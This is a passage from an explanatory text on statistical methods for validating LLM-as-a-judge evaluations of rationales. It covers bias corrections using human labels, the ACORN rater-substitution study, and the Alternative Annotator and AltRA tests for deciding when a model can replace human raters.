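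The gain is larger when the judge disagrees with people less often. The table keeps the other numbers the same and treats the two sets of pairs as separate.

| Disagreement | Human verdicts alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction | Equivalent number of human verdicts (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.023 | about 480 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.029 | about 295 |
| 30% | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.033 | about 230 |

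The plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge when disagreement exceeds about 23%, so GPT-5.2's rate of nearly 32% would be too high. The judge must also rate many more pairs than people do, or the noise in its own win rate will cancel the benefit.

Inconsistent human verdicts also limit the gain. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, even a judge that always gave the majority view would disagree with a single person about 15% of the time.

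Chen and colleagues also examined the Rogan-Gladen method from medical testing. It estimates how often the judge is right when people prefer A and when they prefer B, then uses those two rates to estimate the human win rate from the judge's. They proved that, in large samples, this method has a larger variance than the plain correction. In the example, it gives 56.7% with a standard error of about 0.051, which is worse than using the human verdicts alone.

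The weighted correction should never do worse than the human verdicts alone in large samples, but it can in small ones, because researchers must estimate λ from the same few verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 human labels. That may be enough for the calculation to run properly, but the interval would be too wide for most comparisons of rationales.

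The correction also requires people to check a random sample of the pairs. If they check only the pairs where the judge's verdict seemed uncertain, they will measure the judge's bias on those pairs and not on the rest. The corrected figure estimates what the human raters would have said about all 2,000 pairs, so any mistake the raters share will remain in it.

### When a model can replace a person

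In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) advise against replacing human raters completely. They had five crowdworkers use eight criteria to rate each of 3,500 explanations for answers to commonsense questions. When they replaced one randomly chosen rater with a large model such as GPT-4o, agreement within the group usually stayed the same or rose, so the model was an acceptable rater by that measure.

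GPT-4o was a less convincing substitute for the whole panel. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority vote of the five people. The highest correlation for any model ranged from 0.93, for whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers, to 0.54, for whether it contained unnecessary information.

Brassard and colleagues also tested models as extra raters. They measured how well the majority vote of a smaller group correlated with that of all five people. Adding a model to a group of one or two people raised the correlation by less than 0.02, and adding a model to a group of three lowered it slightly. Two people and a model reached 0.83, while three people reached 0.89.

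This comparison favours people because the three people's votes, unlike the model's, counted toward the five-person majority used as the standard. A fairer test would compare both groups with a separate panel. The models are also from 2024. Still, the recommendation to use models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation, seems sensible wherever nobody has tested the judge on the task.

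Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a criterion for when replacement is justified. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as the model, and the share who gave the same verdict as the person left out.
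2. Find the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

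Suppose the model matches the other raters better than one person does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and the person's is 80%. The model beats this person with ε = 0.1 (p < 0.01) but not with ε = 0 (p ≈ 0.20). Researchers should therefore choose ε before they see the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the test on nine of them. With so many combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck, so it is safer to choose the model and prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

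The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by turning the first comparison in *ACORN* into a statistical test. The new test repeatedly draws a random set of items and at least three human verdicts on each, replaces one verdict per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the data rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. For example, if people's alpha is 0.56, their disagreement is 0.44, so alpha may fall by at most 0.044.

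About 100 items were often enough for the test. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best of five prompts. The results depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of rationale is weak evidence that a model would pass on another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because otherwise there is little shared opinion for a model to match.

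Both tests check whether a model can replace one typical rater. Replacing the whole panel with a model that passes is riskier, because the separate mistakes of several people can no longer cancel out. A model will also pass if it overrates fluent text as much as the raters do.

Neither test checks whether the model's errors favour one system. The model could pass both tests on rationales of similar length and then overrate a new system that writes longer ones. Researchers who add such a system should have people judge a fresh sample of its rationales, even if the model has already passed.
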